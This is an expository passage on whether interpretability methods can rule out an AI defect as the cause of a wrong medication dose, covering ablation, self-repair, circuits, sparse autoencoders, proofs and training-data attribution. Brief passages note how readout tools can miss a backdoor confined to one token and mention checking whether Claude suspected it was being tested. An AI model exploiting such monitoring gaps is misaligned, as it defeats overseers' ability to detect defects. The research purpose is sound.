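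In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three name movers. The logit of the correct name had exceeded that of the wrong name by 2.57, and this margin fell only to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight backup heads, already known from the earlier work, had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Based on the first result alone, the three name movers would have seemed to account for only 11% of the margin.

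In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such self-repair in whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have taught a network to cope with missing parts. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that study recovered about 70% of the lost effect.

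Suppose the faulty rule sits in a component that adds 2 logits to "330" relative to "150", and that 330 leads by exactly those 2 logits. If the chatbot chooses only between these two figures, at temperature 1, it answers 330 in 88% of runs. With the component switched off and no self-repair, that would fall to 50%. If backups restore 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 logits, the chatbot still answers 330 in 80% of runs, and the component appears to contribute only 0.6 logits. If a perfect backup restores all 2 logits, the component appears to contribute nothing.

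Someone who can only count answers would need about 22 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 50%, but about 340 to have the same chance of detecting the fall to 80%. With a perfect backup, no number of runs would be enough. An investigator with access to the weights can read the probabilities directly, but the backup hides the effect there too.

Nor can an investigator simply divide the 0.6 by 0.3 to get back to 2. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair across several model families, using ordinary training text instead of one narrow task. They first calculated a head's direct effect, meaning the amount it adds straight to the logit of the correct next token. They then resampled the head and compared two changes:

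self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If switching off a head removes its direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, and switching off the head improved the prediction. The rule that backups restore 70% did not hold for late heads in general.

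Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and leaves everything else larger. Some of the rest comes from neurons that had been counteracting the head's output and do so less once the head is removed.

Because repair is usually incomplete, they think it rarely hides the main parts of a circuit, which have much larger effects than other components. But they also say that repair can be complete, or more than complete, on certain narrow sets of prompts. Their overall view should reassure researchers who are looking for causes. It is less reassuring for a maker who wants to rule out a cause, because an incident usually involves a single prompt.

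Even if the engineers correctly find that a backup took over, the maker still has to establish whether the backup is also defective. It may apply the same faulty rule, in which case the engineers removed only part of the defect and the test provides little evidence about the whole defect's effect. Or it may be a sound component that copies 330 from the leaflet. The answer would then have been the same without the rule, and the maker has a but-for defence, although the rule may still count as an actual cause under Halpern's definition.

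### Finding and freezing the backups

Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 and froze the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that the backups could not respond. Freezing them this way closely resembles the freezing step in Halpern's 2015 definition. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Together with the original drop of 0.28, this puts the name movers' contribution at about 0.85, three times the estimate from simple ablation.

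Freezing works only if someone knows which components to freeze, and Gong and colleagues prove that the usual tests may not find them. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same local sensitivity and the same ablation effect, namely zero, in the intact model. No score based on those measurements can separate them. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate twice:

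score = size of its ablation effect with the main components removed − size of its ablation effect with them present

An irrelevant component scores about zero, while a backup scores high because it starts to matter once the main components are gone. The researchers tested the score on all 141 heads other than the name movers. It ranked a randomly chosen one of the eight known backups above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The score therefore depended on the loss of the name movers in particular, not on damage in general. Freezing the eight heads with the highest scores removed 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

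The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the analyst to supply a list of main components, so a maker can use it to look for backups only after locating the faulty rule.

### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

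Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that self-repair is a reaction to damage. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the signal of these core neurons by degrees instead of deleting them. A dose λ of +1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the signal for the opposite verdict.

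A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should contribute nothing new at first and then rise sharply. Most of the components they examined instead followed a straight line:

contribution at dose λ = a constant + γλ

The core neurons could influence 81 directions (neurons or similarly small units), and the slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them. It was negative for 52 of the 68, so these directions, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, were already offsetting the core neurons in the normal run. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

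The two accounts differ on the net effect of the component with the faulty rule in the original run. Suppose the component adds 2 logits and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1.4. Removing the component removes both contributions, so the output changes by 0.6, which is the component's true net effect. With a dormant backup, the component's net effect in the original run was the full 2 logits, and the output changes by only 0.6 because the ablation triggers the backup to add 1.4. Freezing the other component at its original output gives 2 in both cases, so it can't distinguish the accounts, but scaling the first component's output by different amounts can.

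On GPT-2's name-mover task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The backups that Gong and colleagues studied were also active as a group before any removal, already contributing 0.57. Standing counterweights therefore look like a good explanation for much of the self-repair in these experiments, but the main evidence comes from one task with the answer read at a single token. The studies also reach different conclusions about normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it.

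Their more practical finding is that an ordinary ablation applies a dose that the researcher did not choose and that varies from prompt to prompt. If one laboratory zero-ablates a component and another mean-ablates it, they may therefore have run quite different tests. If both report a null result, the second does not straightforwardly replicate the first.

### Null results without any repair

A component can look dispensable even in a network where nothing compensates for its removal. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified model in which several components each add an amount to a score and the sign of the score determines the answer. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions in the two runs being compared, while ablating it removes only its contribution in the run under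 study, so the size of one effect does not limit the size of the other.

If we apply Khemais's figures to the hospital case, a negative score produces 330 mg and a positive one 150 mg. The score in the nurse's run is −1. Each of three components contributes −0.5 in that run and +1 in a matched run with the correct answer. Patching any one of them adds 1.5, which raises the score to +0.5 and corrects the dose. Ablating any one of them raises the score only to −0.5, so the chatbot still answers 330 mg. Ablating two brings the score to zero, and ablation corrects the dose only when all three are ablated.

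An investigator with only the ablation results would rule out each component, although together they determine the answer. The proof is exact only when the components' contributions simply add up, which they don't in a real transformer. Khemais found the same pattern in a small transformer trained on an artificial task.

### When the metric hides the effect

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, applied different metrics to the same patches on the name-mover task. Earlier work had found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer number, then head number), that noticeably reduce GPT-2 small's performance. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

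Using the logit difference as the metric detected both heads, 10.7 and 11.10. Using the probability of the correct name detected 10.7 but missed 11.10. The corrupted run gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Detection required a fall of 0.027, and head 11.10 produced a fall of 0.022. Replacing all the names corrupted the prompt more heavily and reduced the starting probability to 0.0005. Probability then revealed neither head, while the logit difference still could.

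This is a floor effect, meaning the measure is already so near its minimum that it has no room to fall. The choice of corrupted prompt also affected the results. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the three name movers with every metric. When they changed the two names at their first mention instead, almost every technique found all three.

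Accuracy can also hide a component's effect when the model scores near 0% or near 100%. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), Huang tested GPT-2 small on an arithmetic task, where it scored 0%, and a word-copying task, where it scored 99.5%. Accuracy on the arithmetic task could not fall. On the copying task, switching off a head could make the correct word much less likely but leave it as the top prediction, so accuracy might stay the same. The log-probability of the correct answer could still change in both tasks. In the hospital, checking only whether the chatbot still writes "330" would miss even the 0.6-logit effect that survived self-repair in the worked example.

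Huang also found a programming error in existing ablation code. The code was meant to zero a single head, but it acted after the layer had mixed the outputs of all its heads, so it erased an arbitrary slice of the mixture. Across the 144 heads, the results of the faulty and corrected versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A maker could get a null result from such code without having switched off the suspected component. Huang concludes that neither a positive nor a null result from a single-head ablation is "self-certifying".

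### Patches that work by a route the model did not use

A maker might instead try to show that something other than the rule caused the answer. If its engineers patch the activations that seem to carry the leaflet's text and the answer changes to 150 mg, the maker might blame the leaflet. But a patch can also change an output through a pathway that was inactive in the original run, as Makelov and colleagues demonstrated for patches that replace only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction.

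An invented example with two units shows how this can happen. Unit P is 1 when the leaflet is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing downstream uses it. Unit Q strongly affects the dose but is 0 in both runs. The engineers choose a direction that gives P and Q equal weight and copy the leaflet run's value along it into the run without the leaflet. P moves from −1 to 0, and Q moves from 0 to 1. The dose changes because of Q, although the leaflet had no effect on Q. Copying both units in full is a useful check here because it would have left Q at 0 and the dose unchanged.

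According to Khemais, this illusion can pass the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity. Ahmad and colleagues note that a later reply disputes the claim, so investigators shouldn't assume that every patch along a direction is suspect. They still need some evidence that the pathway was active in the original run.

A component may also seem important because the network is fragile at the point where researchers disturb it. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in a family of image classifiers. For each block, they compared a mean ablation with a control disturbance of exactly the same size at the same place. They made the control by shuffling the ablation's values among the block's channels, and they call it a size-matched null. "Null" here means a baseline, not a test that found nothing.

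Removing the block that looked most important in the smallest classifier lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, while the shuffled disturbances used as controls lowered it by 1.29 on average. The drop in accuracy therefore gave little information about what that block computed. But in DeiT-Small, another image classifier, seven of twelve layers differed significantly from their controls. A maker should run this kind of comparison before blaming a component for an output.

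Even a sound finding that the leaflet contributed to the wrong dose doesn't prove that the rule didn't contribute too, because the error may have needed both, or either one may have been enough by itself.

### Making a null result informative

Joint ablation is the most direct way to account for backup components. Kousar and Zia found that removing all the blocks of one type lowered performance by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. In the smallest classifier, removing all six attention blocks lowered performance by 20.6 points, although the individual losses added up to about 3. Size-matched controls that disturbed the same blocks together compounded much less, at most 2.5 times, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the blocks computed.

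If the chatbot still answers 330 mg after engineers remove the suspected component and every plausible backup, the null result is much stronger evidence than one from a single ablation. If the answer changes, the maker has learned less, because a large joint ablation may also remove components that do the arithmetic correctly. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and current models are far larger. Conditional co-ablation avoids most of that work, but engineers must first know the main component.

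A positive control shows whether a test can detect the kind of effect it is looking for. Kousar and Zia disabled, one block at a time, a mechanism that lets certain blocks adjust to each input, and accuracy barely changed. The mechanism might have been unimportant, or their method might have failed to disable it. So they ran the same code on a small language model with a copying task that depends on the mechanism, and copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero.

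The chatbot's maker could train the pounds rule into a copy of a sound model, ablate it with the procedure used in the investigation, and check whether the dose changes. If it doesn't, the procedure's null result for the real rule is weak evidence. Even if it does, some doubt remains, since a deliberately planted rule may be easier to locate than one the model learned from scattered examples.

The maker should also choose a metric that can register small effects, such as the logit difference between "330" and "150", and decide beforehand how small an effect counts as negligible. A non-significant difference doesn't show that the effect is negligible. Kousar and Zia fixed a margin of 0.10 percentage points before their main runs and required the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between real and control damage to fall within it. Averaged over the blocks of their smallest classifier,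 the interval ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points, which passed. They warn that such a margin is easy to meet when ablations do little damage, so they also report the difference as a share of the damage.

Engineers can also reach a null result by trying many prompts, components and types of ablation and reporting only the combination that showed no effect. Huang guarded against the reverse, selecting for a large effect, by choosing the five most important heads on one half of the examples and measuring them on the other half. Their average effect on the log-probability of the correct answer in the second half was 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads. Evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak at first (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger run planned in advance (p = 0.274).

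The chatbot's maker should likewise choose the component, the type of ablation and the metric using one set of prompts, then test them on new prompts with weights in pounds. It should also test the nurse's prompt separately with the same settings, because self-repair varies so much between prompts that an average effect near zero can hide a large effect on the one that led to the wrong dose.

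## Ruling out a defect by explaining the whole computation

Engineers can also try to explain everything that produced the output, rather than removing the suspected defect, and check whether the defect is part of the explanation. If they can trace the chatbot's 330 mg answer from the nurse's prompt to the final token, and no step treats pounds as kilograms, the faulty rule did not contribute to the answer. Backup components don't undermine this method, because a complete explanation would include them, but the reasoning fails if the explanation leaves anything out.

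### Circuits and their tests

Researchers who want to explain a behaviour usually look for a circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a part of the network's graph of units and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. The explanation also needs an interpretation, which is a description of what each part of the circuit computes.

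Wang and colleagues, who mapped the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small, set three tests for a circuit. F(M) is the full model's score on a set of prompts, such as its average logit difference between the right and the wrong name, and F(C) is the score when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M), so the circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself.
- Completeness: the two scores stay close when researchers remove the same components from both, whichever of the circuit's components they choose.
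- Minimality: every component in the circuit matters, in the sense that removing it changes the score noticeably once some set of the others is gone.

"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit of 26 attention heads that reached 87% of the full model's score. The paper concludes that its tests supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

A maker who denies that a defect caused an output needs a complete explanation of the computation. Suppose copying the leaflet and applying the faulty rule would each be enough to make the chatbot write 330, and engineers propose a circuit that contains only the copying. The circuit is faithful because it still produces 330, and minimal because it fails to do so without the copying. Only the completeness test reveals that the faulty rule is missing. When the engineers remove the copying from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit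 stops writing 330 but the full model still writes it.

This test is also the hardest to pass. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets to remove, so researchers test only some of them. Even a perfect score would not rule out a defect, because a defect and a counterweight can both lie outside the circuit and cancel each other. Suppose the leaflet gives 330 a lead of 1 logit, the rule adds 2 and a counterweight subtracts 2. A circuit containing only the leaflet's contribution then matches the full model exactly. But if an investigator holds the counterweight fixed and removes the rule, 330 falls behind by 1 logit, so the rule is an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition.

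### Many explanations of the same behaviour

Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit and run each as if it were a separate network. They found that 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each as sequences of logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

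They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that compute XOR. They searched the network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when they made the same changes to both. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network they trained had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but they found no further significant fall beyond four gates. The reduction gives some reason to hope that models trained on many tasks have fewer alternative explanations.

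In the hospital's case, one valid circuit might produce 330 through the leaflet and another through the rule. A maker who publishes the first has shown only that an explanation without the defect exists. To rule out the defect, the maker would have to show that it is absent from every explanation that passes the tests, even if there are several. Someone could check all 85 circuits in the XOR network, but nobody can list the circuits in a commercial language model.

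These were toy networks, and the results may not carry over to large transformers. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

They also discuss the reply that several explanations can coexist if each one helps people predict and control the model. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix the chatbot, but it doesn't help a maker who has to establish what happened in a particular run. They discuss a stricter standard, drawn from the theory of causal abstraction, that would serve the maker better. Under this standard, the explanation has to account for all of the network's internal states, and researchers have to justify on causal grounds whatever they leave out.

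An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to emotion, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results in AI, where several interpretability methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. A maker should therefore also run its method on such a network. If the resulting explanation is just as plausible, the plausibility of the method's explanation of the leaflet is not evidence that it is correct.

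### Assumptions that researchers leave out

An experiment supports a causal claim only under conditions that the experiment does not check. Economists call these identification assumptions and normally state them at the start of a paper. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. The first is completeness again, which a maker assumes when it says "our circuit explains the dose, and the rule is not in it".

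Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers, including Wang and colleagues' circuit paper and Anthropic's main early work on sparse autoencoders. One coder read each paper and scored it on four questions. The first was what kind of claim the abstract made. Two abstracts made explicit causal claims without naming a basis, and the other eight only implied causation. The table gives the results for the remaining three questions.

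| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of identification assumptions (yes = a dedicated section) | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could have falsified the claim | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A validation score, such as faithfulness, used in place of stated assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that kept validation and identification apart were both mainly about ways in which the methods fail.

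Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts do not estimate how common the practice is. They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no section dedicated to assumptions. This adds little, because such a section would be in the main text, and the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. The coders also agreed only modestly on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Depending on how disagreements were settled, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score as a substitute for assumptions.

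The proposed remedy would suit an incident report as well as a research paper. Authors should state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In a numbered section, they should list each assumption with the reasons for believing it, and then test it, show how the result changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss what remains of the conclusion if a main assumption fails. The chatbot's maker would have to list the assumption that no pathway outside its circuit affected the dose, so a claimant's expert would know exactly which claim to challenge.

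### The part that remains unexplained

Single neurons often respond to several things, so many researchers explain models in terms of features extracted by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe the result in terms equivalent to:

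h = b + Dz + e

Here h is the activation, b a constant, D the dictionary, z the strength of each feature, and e the error, which is whatever the dictionary failed to capture. If part of the faulty rule's signal is in e, engineers who switch off every feature that concerns weights will leave that part untouched. If they also discard e, they lose everything else the dictionary missed, so a changed answer is no longer evidence that the rule was responsible.

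The error has been large. Bushnaq estimated in 2024, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate was an extrapolation and covered only a single layer, while a circuit that spans several layers needs several autoencoders. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the point seemed true but that converting the error into computing power was difficult.

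A small error also would not prove that the dictionary contains the right features. Lin and Liu cite experiments from 2025 in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test on artificial data with 128 known features. A common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it used 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it used 50.

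Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field was wrong to give up on neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, he reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

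If he is right, engineers could examine a model's own parts without the error that a dictionary introduces. The maker would still have much work left, because 2–4% of a million poles is 20,000 to 40,000, and a list of what neurons respond to does not yet explain how they produced 330.

Attribution graphs come closer to explaining the whole computation. A graph estimates how features affect each other and the next token for one prompt and one completion. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one to study a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. In the graph, features for an answer the model had computed earlier outweighed those for the tool's result. This is useful evidence of what drove the answer, but the features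 for the tool's result may still have had some effect.

These graphs also had limited coverage when Anthropic introduced them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) reported that the graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Those graphs took the model's attention patterns as given. In the hospital case, such a graph might show that the model used the leaflet's figure, but not why it attended to the leaflet instead of the letters "lb".

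The largest laboratories have since moved away from complete explanations. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but this had proved difficult, and it now favours work that could improve safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a growing need for forensic investigation of misbehaving models. Demand for explanations of incidents is therefore rising while the developers best placed to supply complete ones no longer make them their main goal.

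### When a readout finds no trace

Lindsey considers translating activations into text more tractable, but not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A maker could use such a tool, or a probe (a small classifier trained to detect a concept in activations), to support the weaker argument that it examined the model's internals during the incident and found no sign of the defect.

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are the most developed tools of this kind described here. One language model writes a short description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The versions they evaluated in May 2026 explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations, leaving 20–40% unexplained.

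That average is weak evidence about a rare defect. Suppose a backdoor's signal appears at one token in 100,000 and makes up half of the variation in the activation there. A tool that always missed the signal would lose only 0.000005 from its average score.

The descriptions also often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to broad themes and to claims that recur across several tokens. This helps avoid false alarms, but it makes a brief or specific trace of a defect easier to dismiss. Sampling can also miss such a trace. To check whether Claude suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each response. A sample of that size would miss a trace confined to one token of a 500-token response 90% of the time.

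Probes and feature dictionaries can also miss information. A probe may test for a concept in one place when the network represents it across many. In a sparse autoencoder, a specialised feature can activate in place of a general one, so a feature for "weight in pounds" may stay inactive when one for "child's weight in pounds" is active. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

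A more basic difficulty is that some defects may never appear as a concept. The faulty rule could consist of weights that multiply 22 by 15 regardless of the unit. The activations would then contain 22 and later 330, but nothing that means "pounds mistaken for kilograms". Even a perfect translation of every activation would include both numbers but no mention of the mistake.

Positive findings are easier to rely on than negative ones because investigators can confirm them by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Those examples would have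 been in the training data even if the descriptions had not mentioned language.

### Proofs over a limited set of inputs

A proof can cover every case in a defined set, while testing a sample leaves some cases untested. Suppose the hospital's dosing tool is a small network that accepts only a form with 200 possible weights, two units and 50 drugs, which makes 20,000 possible inputs. If the tool generates its output without random sampling, engineers can run every input with and without the suspected component. If the output is identical every time, nothing the tool has produced from that form depended on the component. This would rule out the component as a cause under the but-for test. The engineers could also test whether it was a redundant cause by repeating the runs with possible backups frozen or removed.

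When there are too many inputs or internal values to try, a proof has to use bounds. If 330 leads every other answer by 2 logits, and engineers prove that no possible output of the component changes that lead by more than 1.5, the component cannot have decided the answer, provided the software always picks the most likely token. If the software instead samples randomly between 330 and 150 at temperature 1, a fall in the lead from 2 to 0.5 would lower the probability of 330 from 88% to 62%, so the proof would no longer rule out the component.

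Gross and colleagues (2024) tested such methods in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained very small transformers, with one layer of attention and no MLP, to pick the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. A proof by brute force checks every input. The researchers looked for shorter proofs that use an understanding of how the model works, and found that a more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds. Such proofs therefore test an explanation, because a plausible but wrong account of the mechanism yields a weak bound or none.

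But an accuracy bound does not exclude a defect. If engineers prove that a model is right on at least 95% of inputs, the nurse's prompt may be among the rest, and after an incident it probably is. The maker needs a proof about the defect's effect on the model's output for that prompt, or for a set of inputs that contains it.

Verification software can prove statements closer to this, for example that a circuit gives the same answer as the full network for every input within a certain range. These proofs also cover networks far smaller than a commercial chatbot. One reason is that small unexplained errors add up, which Gross and colleagues identified as a main obstacle. Suppose 100 parts of a network each shift the lead of 330 by 0.05 logits in an unknown direction. If the directions are random, the total shift will typically be around 0.5 logits. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in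 which all 100 parts reduce the lead, by a total of 5 logits, which is more than enough to overturn a lead of 2.

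## Ruling out training data as the source

A model learns its wrong rules from training data, so a maker can also defend itself by denying that particular data led to the output. In the hospital's case, the claimant might find pharmacy forum pages in the training data whose writers multiply 15 mg by a child's weight in pounds. The maker replies that the chatbot would have answered 330 mg even if it had been trained without these pages. This but-for claim compares the chatbot with a specific model, the one that the same training method would have produced from the same data minus the pages. Tests on activations leave the comparison model unspecified. A successful defence still rules out only these pages as the cause, because the chatbot may have learned the faulty rule from other text.

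### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the pages and give it the nurse's prompt. When researchers remove a single example, they call this leave-one-out retraining, and they judge faster methods against its results. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) notes that even a layperson can understand the method, but that hardly anyone outside industry could afford to train some leading models even once.

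Retraining once provides little evidence, because two runs on identical data produce different models if their random seeds differ. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, varied only the seed and found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. Suppose the lead of "330" over "150" has a standard deviation of 0.3 logits across seeds, and the forum pages increase the lead by 0.1 logits. The maker would need to train about 140 models with the pages and 140 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

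Researchers have done this only on a small scale. To measure the effects of 50 training examples, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the examples. In an experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), predictions of what would happen without a given example were almost uncorrelated with the results of individual runs. But removing an example slightly changed the average over a very large number of runs, and the predictions captured those changes.

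Averaging over seeds also measures what a training method tends to produce, but the nurse got her answer from one particular model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes this from "single-model" attribution, which estimates how a specific model would have turned out if its training data had been different but its starting weights and data order had stayed the same. That is closer to what a court has to decide.

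Retraining can support a strong claim that particular training data did not cause an output. If models trained with and without the pages both answer 330 mg to the nurse's prompt in 90% of runs, Tian and Pearl's upper bound implies that the answer she received probably did not depend on the pages. A maker can realistically run this test when the suspect data came from fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset. For pre-training data, the maker usually has to rely on estimates.

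### Influence functions and other estimates

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting an example without retraining. It uses the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text. For a training example z and a dataset of N examples:

change in the loss on the output when z is deleted ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z), the training gradient, describes how the loss on z changes with each weight, and therefore in which direction z pulled the weights during training.
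- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. It converts the pull into a movement. Where the loss is flat, losing one example moves the weights a long way, and where it is steep, the other examples hold them in place.
- ∇L(output), the test gradient, describes how that movement changes the loss on the output.

A positive result means the output would have been less likely without z. A maker would like to present a result near zero, which means the estimated effect is negligible.

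For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Some methods leave it out and compare the two gradients directly. Others, such as EK-FAC, approximate it in blocks. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum from which the loss rises in every direction, which is usually not true of neural networks.

To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a function, typically a weighted sum, that predicts each model's output from the list of examples it was trained on. TRAK, a later method, estimates similar weights from compressed gradients and needs far fewer trained models.

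### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers commonly grade attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score, which Ilyas and Engstrom compute as follows.

1. They delete a random part of the training data, such as 1%, train a model on the rest and measure its loss on the chosen output. They repeat this for many random deletions.
2. They use the attribution method to predict the same losses without retraining.
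3. They calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means that the method ordered the deletions perfectly, and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the real one.

Earlier studies compared estimates with the retraining results for single examples. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, obtained a rank correlation of 0.97 for a tiny network trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Without weight decay, the correlation fell to 0.51. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, it was below 0.15 for both test images. The retraining results for this classifier were themselves unreliable, because simply training it for longer on all the data lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679.

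Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the formula and retraining. The formula starts from the finished model instead of from random weights, practical versions keep the new weights close to the old ones, and they treat unfinished training as finished. In effect, influence functions estimate how the finished model would change if it were made worse at the deleted example while its other predictions and its weights were disturbed as little as possible. On five image classifiers, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with the effect of that change, but only −0.08 to 0.12 with the effect of retraining from scratch.

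Bae and colleagues reasonably argue that the altered question is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, but it is inadequate for the maker, who has to describe a model that never saw the forum pages. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) also adopted the altered question when they extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

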